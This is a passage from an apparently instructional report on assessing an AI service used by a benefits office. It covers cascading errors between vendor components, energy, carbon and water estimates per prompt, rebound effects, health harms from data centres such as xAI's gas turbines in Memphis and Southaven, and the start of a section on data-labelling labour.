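The benefits office can draw its own managers and caseworkers in detail, but the diagram may show the vendor's product as a single box. That box can contain services from several companies, and each service changes what the next one receives. Neumann and Singh (2026) call this a cascade in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*.

Their example is a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the person's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the combination as a mental-health crisis. The company's server receives a crisis plan and passes it to a language model, which writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee's passing stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report. The language model may have responded well to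 the information it received, so testing it separately could miss the problem.

Each supplier usually sees and controls only its own part. The database company may not know how the classifier uses the messages, and the model's developer may not know that a classifier exists. Publishing the model's internal workings would not solve this, because the surrounding services could remain hidden. An audit of the finished chatbot might catch the excessive response without revealing which combination of parts produced it.

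A similar chain could lead to a wrongful fraud check if the benefits product passes notes from the chat to the ranking. A claimant writes, "My brother is staying for a week and helping with the rent." A summarising tool shortens this to "brother lives with claimant and pays rent". Another tool finds no brother on the claim and reports an undeclared resident. The ranking moves the claim near the top, and a caseworker with a large backlog suspends the payment. The error in the summary became harmful because every later step relied on it.

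Neumann and Singh propose that auditors look for such chains by tracing data, and changes to it, at the points where components meet. Auditors would also vary the configuration to see how the system's behaviour changes, and check whether safety filters still work when other components change the filters' inputs. They would involve the people who build, use and are affected by the system, since each group sees different parts of it.

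An auditor would save the text of the claimant's message before and after each step, then run the message through the system again without the summarising tool. If the claim no longer ranked near the top, the auditor would have good evidence that the summary affected its ranking. Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical, because five components that can each be on or off have 32 combinations, and ten have 1,024. The STPA results can identify which combinations could lead to a wrongful suspension, so that the auditor can test those first.

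Neumann and Singh present these ideas as directions for research, not as a tested procedure. Their chatbot example shows how a cascade could happen but not how often one does. Tracing also depends on suppliers' cooperation, and they may have good reasons to keep some details private. For example, publishing the instructions behind a safety filter could help people get around it. The office could instead accept confidential access for its auditor. It should also require the vendor to keep records of each step at least until the appeal deadline has passed, because a claimant cannot effectively challenge a fraud flag if nobody can reconstruct where it came from.

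## Measuring energy, emissions and water

STPA can help the benefits office find ways the assistant might harm claimants, but it does not show how much electricity or water the service uses. A first estimate of electricity use can be based on Google's published figure of 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant. At that rate, the office's 200,000 monthly prompts would use 48 kWh, about as much as a household on 1,000 kWh a month uses in a day and a half.

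The true figure could be several times higher, depending on what the office counts as a prompt, which machines it includes, and how many of its prompts are typical.

### Units, boundaries and carbon accounting

Analysts often use one prompt as the functional unit, which counts a question about opening hours the same as a request to check a forty-page tenancy agreement. A million tokens is a more uniform unit, but neither unit shows whether the user got a useful answer. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) proposes counting only successes. In its tests, the model Mistral Small 24B completed every task but succeeded at only 76% of them, so its energy per completed task was about a quarter lower than its energy per successful one.

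Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, divide emissions into operational ones, which come from running the equipment, and embodied ones, which come from making, installing and disposing of it. They give two basic formulas for the operational part:

- energy = power × running time × PUE
- carbon = energy × carbon intensity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.1 means cooling and other overheads add 10% to the computers' electricity use. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide released for each kilowatt-hour, and there are two common ways to choose its value.

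*Location-based* accounting uses the average for the grid that supplies the data centre. *Market-based* accounting uses the electricity that the company has contracted to buy, so a company on a coal-heavy grid can lower its figure by buying certificates from a wind farm. The difference can be enormous. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for training its Llama 3.3 model by the location-based method and zero by the market-based one, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting framework for companies. (These tonnes, like most figures below, are of carbon dioxide equivalent, CO2e, which also counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect.)

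Market-based figures give companies a reason to buy clean electricity, but it is less clear whether these purchases lead anyone to build more clean generating capacity. The consultancy Carbone 4 argues in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* that current rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation. The office should ask for both figures, as the corporate framework recommends.

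### Google's measurement of a text prompt

The 0.24 Wh figure comes from Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They metered the machines that served Gemini's text prompts in May 2025, including those running the small supporting models that route and classify prompts. The models have since changed, but according to the corporate framework, Google was still the only leading developer in mid-2026 to publish a per-prompt figure in such detail.

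For every machine and hour, the researchers recorded the power drawn (P) and the time for which Google had assigned the machine to the service (t). They then added up:

- total energy = sum of P × t × PUE
- overhead = sum of P × t × (PUE − 1)
- idle energy = sum of idle power × idle time
- active energy = total − overhead − idle energy

They split the active energy between the accelerators (the chips that do most of the AI computing) and the ordinary processors and memory, in proportion to the power each drew. They divided each part by the number of prompts to get the energy per prompt.

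The researchers also calculated a narrower figure, similar to what a laboratory benchmark would produce. It covers only the accelerators in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt.

| Part | Narrow method (Wh) | Full method (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory | Left out | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | Left out | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | Left out | 0.02 |
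| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Using the fleet average instead of the most efficient data centres adds 0.04 Wh, and widening the measurement boundary adds the other 0.10 Wh. Idle machines belong in the total because Google keeps them ready for breakdowns and surges in demand.

To estimate carbon emissions, Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the energy, 0.00024 kWh, by Google's market-based average for 2024, 94 grams per kWh, which gives about 0.023 grams. They added 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware, and reported a rounded total of 0.03 grams. Using Google's location-based average of 345 grams per kWh would raise the electricity's share to 0.083 grams and the total to 0.093. The choice of accounting method therefore nearly triples the estimate for the same hardware and electricity use.

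To estimate water use, Google left out the overhead energy and multiplied the rest by 1.15 litres per kWh, the average amount that evaporates at its data centres. The rounded figures give about 0.25 millilitres, while Google reports 0.26.

To calculate Google's "median", the researchers found the average for each model, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for whichever model served the middle prompt. They did not rank individual prompts. They chose this method because a few long prompts and poorly used machines can raise the overall average, making it a bad guide to typical use. But an office that wants its total consumption needs the overall average, which accounts for the most resource-intensive prompts, and Google did not publish it.

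### The dispute over Google's figures

Two researchers whose earlier estimates Google cited, Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao, objected to Google's study in interviews with The Verge. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* reports their complaints that Google left out the water that power stations use to generate its electricity, used market-based carbon figures, and compared its own median with averages from their work. The article adds that the study excludes training.

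In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, the blogger Andy Masley replied with an estimate of 1.62 millilitres in total per prompt, using 0.3 Wh of energy per prompt and a US estimate of 4.52 litres of water per kWh generated. With Google's figure of 0.24 Wh, the total is about 1.3 millilitres. That is five times what Google reported, but tiny beside the 1,600 litres a day that Masley gives for an average American's water footprint, including food and electricity. He agrees that Google's comparison with Ren's work was misleading. Google had cited up to 50 millilitres per prompt, whereas Ren's average for US data centres was 16.9.

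The critics are right about the accounting, and Masley is right about the size of this correction. Adding the power stations' water brings the benefits office to about 270 litres a month, and location-based accounting brings its electricity emissions from 4.5 to 17 kilograms. Neither would be likely to change the office's decision. (Where the water comes from can matter a great deal to people living nearby.)

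The objection about the median is harder to answer because nobody outside Google can calculate the correction. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, David Mytton, who writes about sustainable computing, was impressed by the study's detail but notes that it gives no percentiles, such as the energy used by the most demanding 1% of prompts, so readers can't see the worst cases. He also notes that the study covers only text in the Gemini app, which leaves out images, video and the AI answers in Google's search engine.

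### Adding hardware and training

Three other works count more of the life cycle than Google did, or a different part of it.

| | Google's Gemini study | Mistral Large 2 | Lucie 7B | Corporate framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional unit | The median text prompt | A 400-token reply, and the model as a whole | One pre-training campaign | A million tokens |
| Answering prompts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
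| Training | No | Yes, in the model's total | Yes, without failed runs | Yes, on a separate line |
| Making the hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carbon accounting | Market-based | Location-based | Average for the French grid | Both |
| Water | At the data centre | At the data centre and upstream | At the data centre | No |

The French developer Mistral commissioned a life cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2, and two outside consultancies reviewed the assessment. According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), the model had caused 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water by January 2025. Mistral's wording is ambiguous but appears to include 18 months of use in these totals, although PC Gamer attributes them entirely to training. A 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant causes 1.14 grams of CO2e and consumes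 45 millilitres of water.

Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's. Counting Google's electricity emissions on a location basis narrows the gap to about 12 times. The rest could come from a larger model, less efficient machines or a fuller count of manufacturing. Mistral doesn't report the electricity used per reply, so a buyer cannot separate these causes. Mistral calls the study a first approximation, partly because data on the manufacture of AI chips are poor.

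**Lucie 7B.** Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) explain their calculation in much more detail in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*. Pre-training, the main stage of training, took 574,564 hours of chip time on a French public supercomputer. Each hour caused 36.7 grams of CO2e, for a total of 21.1 tonnes. Electricity caused 54% of the emissions, and most of the rest came from making the equipment.

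That split depends on France's very clean grid, which emits 21.7 grams per kWh. If the same machines ran on electricity at 345 grams per kWh, the equipment's share would fall to about 5%. The split also depends on how long the equipment lasts. Léobet and colleagues spread the emissions from manufacturing the computers over ten years; over five, the equipment's share would rise to about 55%.

Their water figure, 76 cubic metres, seems about double the correct amount for what it covers. They assigned Lucie 5% of the whole site's water because Lucie used 5% of the chip time on one group of machines, but that group uses less than half of the site's electricity. They also left out the water used to generate the electricity, which would come to roughly 450 cubic metres at the French rate they quote, much more than the overcount.

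*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* sets out a corporate framework for customers that do not run their own models, such as the benefits office. It offers three levels of precision, based on the customer's spending, its token use, or figures from its provider. In an invented example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on AI, the spending method gives 13.4 tonnes of CO2e and token counts give 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes. Provider data would give 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes if providers published it.

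The spending method would work even worse for the benefits office. Its fees of $180,000 a year, multiplied by the framework's 0.134 kilograms per dollar, come to 24 tonnes. Generating the electricity for its prompts emits about 0.2 tonnes on a location basis. Including hardware and training would raise the smaller figure, but most of the gap is probably because the fee also pays for software, staff and profit.

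Training is the most uncertain part of the estimate. Under the framework's assumptions, training a leading model emits 10,000 tonnes, and the model then processes 100 trillion tokens. Training would therefore add 0.05 grams to a 500-token prompt, compared with 0.083 grams for Google's electricity. If developers replaced the model after a tenth as many tokens, training would add 0.5 grams and be by far the largest part of the prompt's emissions. No leading developer discloses how many tokens its models process, which is a good reason to report training on its own line.

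### Reasoning models and agents

The published figures for chat prompts are of little use for assessing reasoning models and agents, which vendors now sell widely. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and agents make many calls to a model to complete one task. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) gathered 134 published estimates and adjusted them to a common boundary. By these estimates, a short chat answer uses 0.34 Wh, a reasoning answer 4.7 Wh, and one programming task given to a coding agent 150 Wh.

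The chat figure is fairly reliable because five independent estimates for ordinary chat services agree within a factor of 1.8. But nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modelling study, and the agent figure comes from analysts who estimated energy from their token use.

Direct measurements confirm that the differences are large. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) measured the energy that models used on AIME, a school mathematics competition. Among models that scored above 80%, the graphics chips used 1.5 to 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent used about 830 Wh to complete one task from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. The graphics chips accounted for only 55–59% of the machine's power, so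 figures for the chips alone, like those for AIME, leave out much of the energy used.

The 830 Wh figure is probably too high for a commercial service, because the researchers ran one agent at a time. Providers process many customers' requests together, which spreads the power over more work. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models and found that energy use could vary by a factor of three to five depending on how fully the chips were used, and by a factor of 25 depending on the type of task.

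An assessor cannot calculate an agent's energy use by multiplying its tokens by a fixed amount of energy, because some tokens need less processing than others. An agent sends the model its whole working record at each step, and the model can reuse stored results for the parts it has already processed. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites a median of 68,000 tokens per request for GitHub's coding agent. The model had already processed about 93% of these, so only about 5,000 needed fresh processing.

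In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) simulated AI use at Australian universities and compared the total electricity use with the shortcut of multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts that users type. The shortcut's estimate was too low by a factor of 3.4 for present use, and by about 15 in a scenario for 2030 with many more agents. The most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. These results depend on an assumed mix of tasks. A university with 20,000 students would use 17.3 megawatt-hours a year on average, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 47.1.

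The same choices change the benefits office's estimate:

| Assumption | Electricity a month | Location-based CO2 from electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only, in the most efficient data centres | 20 kWh | 7 kg |
| Google's full method | 48 kWh | 17 kg |
| As above, but one prompt in 20 gets a reasoning answer (4.7 Wh) | 93 kWh | 32 kg |
| Google's figure multiplied by 3.4, as in the university simulation | 163 kWh | 56 kg |
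| Google's full method, but one prompt in 100 starts an agent's task (150 Wh) | 348 kWh | 120 kg |

In the third and fifth rows, the median prompt still uses 0.24 Wh. If the vendor adds a form-filling agent, the office should ask for a new figure, even though such an agent may well use less energy than a coding agent. It might also ask whether the task needs an agent. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several ways of doing software work with language models and found that energy use generally rose with the complexity of the agent setup.

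### From one office to all data centres

Even the highest figure in the table is about a third of one household's electricity use. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that AI's total consumption is small, or to work out the office's share from an alarming global total.

ChatGPT reportedly handles 2.5 billion prompts a day. Sam Altman, the head of its developer, OpenAI, said in 2025 that an average prompt uses 0.34 Wh, but did not explain the method. At that rate, ChatGPT's prompts would use 0.85 million kWh a day, or about 0.3 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kWh) a year. This would be about 0.06% of the roughly 485 TWh that the International Energy Agency estimates all the world's data centres used in 2025. The research firm Gartner put the 2025 total at 447 TWh, according to Bahi, and the difference between the two estimates is more than a hundred times ChatGPT's estimated use.

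The gap remains even when only energy used for AI is counted. Gartner expects servers designed for AI to use about 175 TWh in 2026, or 31% of a 565 TWh total. If ChatGPT's prompts used ten times as much energy as Altman's figure implies, they would still account for less than 2% of the 175 TWh. The rest includes training and experiments, images and video, agents, other companies' services, and AI features that run without anybody typing a prompt, none of which are included in a per-prompt figure for text.

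Bahi uses a simple calculation to show how electricity demand depends on the kind of use. If a billion people each use E watt-hours a day, the average demand is E ÷ 24 gigawatts. Ten short chat answers per person a day would need about 0.14 gigawatts. One coding-agent task per person a day would need 6.25 gigawatts, or 55 TWh a year, which is more than a tenth of what all data centres used in 2025.

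De Vries-Gao estimates that AI systems use roughly 310 to 760 billion litres of water a year, according to his university, VU Amsterdam. The International Energy Agency put the 2023 figure for all data centres at 560 billion litres, but he believes that this greatly understates the water used to generate their electricity. His total is compatible with a figure of a millilitre or two per text prompt, because it covers everything that AI systems do.

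A per-prompt figure can help the office compare two vendors, as long as both measure within the same system boundary and use the same kind of prompt. A grid planner needs to know the total electricity use and where it occurs.

### Whether greater efficiency lowers the total

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for Google's median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. The corporate framework gives this factor as 47, but that was the fall in emissions from electricity. The median is the average energy per prompt for one model, so moving most users to a smaller model could produce much of such a drop. Total energy for prompts would still have risen if the average across all models had fallen as fast as the median and Gemini had handled more than 33 times as many prompts.

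A rebound effect occurs when efficiency makes a service cheaper, people use more of it, and some of the expected saving is lost. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) defines the size of the effect as the percentage of the expected saving that does not materialise. If the rebound exceeds 100%, consumption rises, which economists call backfire.

Suppose the vendor halves the energy per prompt, so the office expects to save 24 of its 48 kWh. If the lower cost leads the office to handle 300,000 prompts a month instead of 200,000, it uses 36 kWh and saves only 12, a rebound of 50%. At 500,000 prompts it uses 60 kWh, and the rebound is 150%.

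*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) explains that a direct rebound of this kind requires both an improvement in efficiency and a response in demand to the lower cost. Rebound can also be indirect, when people spend the money they saved on something else that uses energy. One estimate for the Spanish economy put the total long-run rebound at 87% of the expected saving, but it covered energy efficiency in general rather than AI specifically.

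There is suggestive evidence that growth in AI use outweighs efficiency gains. *Energy per Successful Goal* cites Uber, where the price paid per token halved in a year while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. If the energy per token also halved, the energy used to process Uber's tokens would have risen to 2.75 times its earlier level. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that Google's total emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite its efficiency gains.

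But rising use alone does not establish a rebound, because some of the growth would have happened anyway. Uber might have adopted AI just as quickly at the old price. Figures for data centres as a whole have the same problem. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that their workload grew by 340% while their energy use grew by only 20–70%. If the workload would have grown that much regardless, efficiency prevented a far larger increase in energy use and the rebound was zero, but if cheaper computing caused all of the growth, efficiency backfired by raising energy use. The actual rebound is presumably somewhere between, and measuring it requires an estimate of how much computing people would have bought at the old price.

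The benefits office can at least watch for a rebound in its own service. Its contract should require the vendor to report each model's monthly electricity use, along with the number of prompts and agent tasks. If the vendor advertises a more efficient model and total electricity use still rises, the office can see whether claimants asked more questions or the product began making more calls per question.

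## Assessing harm around data centres and hardware production

A kilogram of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate wherever a power station releases it, but soot and nitrogen oxides mainly harm the people who breathe them. The damage from these pollutants depends on the wind and on how many people live downwind, so a global average per prompt cannot show how it varies from place to place.

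*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared sites for training one large language model, which would take about 30 million kWh. Pollution from generating that electricity would do $0.23 million of damage to people's health at a data centre in Prineville, Oregon, and $2.51 million at one in Altoona, Iowa. At those rates, the benefits office's 48 kWh a month would do between 37 cents and $4 of damage. Low carbon emissions don't reliably indicate low health costs. Across one technology company's US sites, those with lower carbon emissions tended, if anything, to have higher health costs.

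The office's share is tiny, but people who live beside a data centre are exposed to all of its noise and fumes, so the assessor has to look at the whole site as well as the office's share.

### What to examine at a site

| Burden | What to find out | What an average can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines and backup generators | Number, type, pollution controls and hours of use | Hundreds of generators starting together in a power cut |
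| Power stations | Which ones supply the site, and who lives downwind | Harm in another state |
| Water | Use on the hottest days, compared with what the local supply can spare | Shortages in a dry summer |
| Noise | Levels at nearby homes at night, including low hums | Sleep lost to a sound that seems moderate over 24 hours |
| Land | Previous use, drainage, and distance to homes and schools | Who lives next door |

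Suppose a data centre uses 1 million litres of water a day on average but 3 million on the hottest days, when the town can spare only 2 million. The town would run short on the days when its residents need the most water, and the annual average would not show this.

The harm from backup generators varies even more. In 2023, those at Virginia's data centres emitted about 7% of what their permits allowed, mostly during routine testing. Han and colleagues estimate that emissions at 10% of the permitted level would cause 13–19 deaths a year and $220–300 million in health costs, with costs rising to $2.2–3.0 billion if a long regional power cut pushed emissions to the permitted limit. Loudoun County has the most data centres, but in the 10% case its households would each bear only about $30 a year in health costs, compared with $100 in Fairfax City and $47 in Montgomery County, Maryland.

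### From electricity use to a health cost

Han and colleagues also produced the estimate that US data centres could cause $11.7–20.9 billion in health costs in 2028. They used COBRA, a screening tool from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and worked in six steps:

1. **Electricity demand.** Data centres used 176 TWh in 2023. The researchers took two published scenarios for 2028, 325 TWh and 580 TWh.
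2. **Emissions.** They divided the country into 14 grid regions. If data centres use 10% of a region's electricity, the method assigns them 10% of the pollution from its power stations. For backup generators, the researchers assumed 10% of permitted emissions and applied Virginia's rate to every state.
3. **Dispersion.** COBRA estimates how much pollution from each source reaches each county, including fine particles that form in the air from other pollutants.
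4. **Exposure.** It combines the result with the number of people in each county.
5. **Illness.** It estimates deaths, heart attacks, asthma symptoms and other effects from earlier health studies.
6. **Money.** It gives each effect a value in dollars and adds them up.

For deaths from fine particles, the fifth step uses a formula of this kind:

- deaths due to data centres = all deaths × (1 − e^(−β × c))

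Here c is the data centres' contribution to fine particles, in micrograms per cubic metre of air, and β is the strength of the effect. The researchers used a low β of 0.00639 and a high one of 0.01133. In a county with 9,000 deaths a year, a contribution of 0.1 micrograms would account for about 6 deaths with the low value and 10 with the high one.

| | 2023 | 2028, low growth | 2028, high growth |
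|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 433 (320–546) | 705 (529–880) | 1,262 (947–1,576) |
| Health cost, billions | $6.7 (5.0–8.3) | $11.7 (8.9–14.4) | $20.9 (16.0–25.9) |
| Cost per household | $47 | $79 | $142 |

The range of $11.7–20.9 billion reflects only uncertainty about demand. Including uncertainty about health effects widens it to $8.9–25.9 billion. Doubling the generators' assumed emissions would add $1.6 billion in the high-growth case.

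The second step is the weakest because COBRA's emissions data for 2028 take account of regulations only up to May 2018. Cleaner power stations would lower the estimate, while policies that keep coal plants open would raise it. The Environmental Protection Network's *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers*, an advocacy report, lists at least 30 federal actions since January 2025 that the Network expects to increase health risks or shift costs onto communities. The estimate includes none of them, and nobody has calculated their combined effect.

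Assigning data centres a share of a region's pollution in proportion to their electricity use doesn't show how much pollution would disappear without them. Suppose they use 10% of the region's electricity, and a coal plant that causes half of its pollution stays open only to serve them. They would be assigned 10% of the pollution, although without them the plant would close and pollution would fall by half.

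The estimate covers all data centres, including those that handle email, banking and video. If AI's share were the 31% that Gartner expects worldwide in 2026, AI would account for $3.6–6.5 billion. The true share in 2028 could be quite different.

The model also cannot attribute any particular death to data centres, and Han and colleagues warn against using their results to support or oppose a particular project. They call the national burden modest, since even with high growth it would be 3.5% of the health cost of all US fuel burning outside vehicles. But in 2023, households in the worst-affected county bore about seven times the national average cost. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help supply Virginia's data centres.

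### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A dispute on the border between Tennessee and Mississippi shows what evidence from a site can add. In 2024, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, began building its Colossus 1 data centre in South Memphis, next to historically Black neighbourhoods. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that thermal images later showed xAI had been running more than 30 gas turbines without permits. The mayor of Memphis defended the project, saying that a quarter of xAI's city property tax would go to neighbourhoods within five miles (Fortune, 2025).

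The company put turbines for its second data centre, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It emailed the state's environmental regulator on 25 July 2025. Jaricus Whitlock, head of the regulator's air division, replied four days later in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025). He accepted that the turbines needed no permit as long as each stayed on a trailer and remained for less than 12 months. He also urged the company to minimise pollution because the area's air quality was already a concern.

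The company brought in 18 turbines that August, and had 46 by May 2026 and 69 by mid-July. The regulator said the company did not need to give notice of new turbines, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026).

In March 2026, after a review of about seven months, the state issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the same site. These turbines must use selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and their emissions of those gases must be monitored continuously. Only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines have SCR.

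*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used data from two satellites to study nitrogen dioxide around the turbines, because the nearest recently active official monitor was 25 km away and had reported no data for 2026 by May. The study compared nitrogen dioxide levels within 5 km of the turbines with levels 10–20 km away, then compared this difference with the difference on the same days and hours in the previous two years.

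From April to July 2026, the extra nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by an amount equal to 49% of the area's earlier average. Relative to each location's usual variation, this was the largest anomaly among 656 US urban locations in any year since 2020. There is strong evidence that the turbines caused the increase. It grew as the company added turbines without SCR, extended downwind and was greatest in weak winds. Two nearby power stations would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the same increase.

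About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. Of these residents, 76% are Black and 27% live in poverty. The satellites measure the gas in the whole column of air above the ground, so a 49% rise does not mean that people breathed 49% more of it.

Qiang and colleagues used a different calculation to estimate deaths. They estimated from the turbines' types and operating patterns that they emitted 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, then modelled the fine particles that would form. This gave 4.4 early deaths a year, valued at $49 million. A second model gave 6.0, and a newer study of how particles affect health raised the main estimate to 8.5. These figures leave out ozone, soot emitted directly by the turbines, and childhood asthma caused by nitrogen dioxide.

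More than 80% of the deaths would occur outside Mississippi, and about half would occur more than 150 km from the site. A study of Southaven alone would therefore miss most of them, while a national total would not show nearby residents' exposure to nitrogen dioxide.

For each unit of electricity, the turbines' nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much harm as the grid's. But in the main model, the total harm is about the same when sulphur dioxide and soot are included, because coal plants on the grid emit so much of both.

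The case for criticising the missing SCR is stronger. Fitting it to the turbines that lack it would prevent about 88% of the deaths. If a turbine stays at the site for only a year or two, SCR costs more over that time than the harm it prevents. Over 30 years on a new turbine, the benefits are about 1.5 to 1.6 times the cost, or less than 0.3 times if only Mississippi residents are counted. The result depends on whether the assessment includes the turbine's use at later sites and harm to people outside the state.

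In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued under the Clean Air Act over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the NAACP said 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and asked for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives an alleged figure of over 5,000 tons, while Qiang and colleagues' hourly estimate comes to about 1,900 metric tons a year. Before comparing these figures, an assessor should check how many turbines each covers and whether it describes possible or actual emissions.

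Neighbours also complained of a constant hum. Some sued xAI and SpaceX in a proposed class action, saying the noise had reduced their home values and quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. The companies replied that several of the claims rested on "flawed legal theories", Law360 later reported.

On permits, xAI argued that it had relied on the regulator's letter. It told the public that it was rapidly replacing the temporary turbines with a permanent plant, investing in emission controls and spending millions of dollars on sound walls and quieter equipment.

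The state sided with the company in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), signed on 30 July, in which both parties agreed that the turbines had not broken state permit rules. The company agreed to add no more turbines and to remove the existing ones by set dates, the last in July 2027. The order allows 13 turbines with SCR to stay beyond 12 months because of delays to the permanent plant. It requires emissions tests only for the 14 turbines with SCR, although Qiang and colleagues estimate that the others produce about 98% of the nitrogen oxides.

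The federal government also tried to stop the NAACP's case, but on 19 October the court refused a Justice Department request to end it. Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department has also filed a claim asking the court to declare that the department has the power to end the case. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the lawsuit. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court. The lawsuit is going ahead, and the order's dates allow many of the turbines to remain well into 2027.

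Tests of Grok, xAI's chatbot, could not have revealed any of this, because the pollution does not depend on the chatbot's output. A release report with an environmental section might not reveal it either, because the section could list the chips but omit their power source.

### Permits and impact assessments as evidence

If the vendor names its data centre, the office's assessor can look for three kinds of air-quality record. The permit application lists the equipment and predicts its emissions. The permit sets limits and monitoring duties, and test or inspection reports show what the equipment emitted. The assessor should also ask for any letter granting an exemption, since a search for permits in Southaven would not have found the temporary turbines.

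A permit limit sets how much a generator may emit, which can differ from how much it actually emits, as the Virginia generators show. Emissions within the limit may still harm people. The US limit for fine particles is an annual average of 9 micrograms per cubic metre, while the World Health Organization recommends 5, and the EPA assumes harm can occur below either level.

An environmental impact assessment describes a site before construction, predicts how a project would change it and compares alternatives. It often covers water, noise and land as well as air. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires such an assessment for major federal actions, so a private data centre that needs only state and local approval may not have one.

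With either kind of document, the assessor should check whether it covers everything on the site. When Mississippi reviewed the permanent plant, it left out the temporary turbines, the site's largest source of nitrogen oxides, because they did not need a construction permit. A draft state plan for controlling ozone until 2036 also omitted them. Someone who read both documents could therefore miss the turbines, even if each document is accurate about what it covers.

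Public notice gives outsiders a chance to find such omissions before construction. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't moves to suppress pushback on data centers*, citing The New York Times, reported that the EPA planned to stop requiring states to seek public comment on permits for "minor" sources of air pollution, though states could still choose to seek it. The category includes laundromats as well as data centres, and there is a reasonable case for exempting laundromats from long consultations.

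A data centre's effects are harder to predict, and outside evidence can change the decision. In Fluvanna County, Virginia, a researcher's health analysis shaped public discussion of a proposed power-plant expansion, which did not go ahead. The EPA's change would not have affected Southaven's temporary turbines, because they were exempt from needing a permit and there was no application to comment on. Residents did get a public hearing on the permanent plant.

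The benefits office can use its contract to protect itself against weaker notice rules. The contract should require the vendor to supply the address of each main data centre, a list of its generators and turbines, and copies of permits, exemptions and test results. It should also require the vendor to tell the office about new applications, so that the office does not depend on a public notice that may never appear.

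### Chips, mines and electronic waste

Han and colleagues left hardware production out of their national estimate because public data are limited. As an example, though, they estimate that Intel's chip factory in Ocotillo, Arizona, causes $26–39 million in health costs a year, a little over half from the factory's own emissions and the rest from its electricity. If the same factory were in Licking County, Ohio, the figure would be $94–156 million. Neither figure includes water use or workers' exposure to chemicals. The assessor also cannot assign either figure to AI without knowing how much of the factory's output goes into AI servers.

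Mining is harder to trace because metal from several mines can mix at a smelter. Knowing how much copper a server contains therefore doesn't help the office identify which river a mine polluted. The office could ask the vendor whether its hardware suppliers publish lists of their smelters and whether anyone independent has inspected those smelters.

The amount of electronic waste depends heavily on how long equipment stays in use. A data centre that replaces its servers every three years discards twice as many as one that keeps them for six, if both have the same number. Léobet and colleagues' ten-year assumption would be optimistic for a company that buys new AI chips whenever they appear. The weight of the waste doesn't show whether a licensed recycler took the old servers or somebody burned the cables in the open to recover the copper. The vendor should therefore report the age at which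 it retires servers, how many it resells, and who receives the rest.

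## Assessing the working conditions behind the system

The benefits office's supplier map still lists no evidence about the labelling contractor. Developers' documents are unlikely to help, since few release reports mention data workers. The assessor has to rely on evidence from workers, courts, auditors and the contractors.

### What the workers do, and for whom

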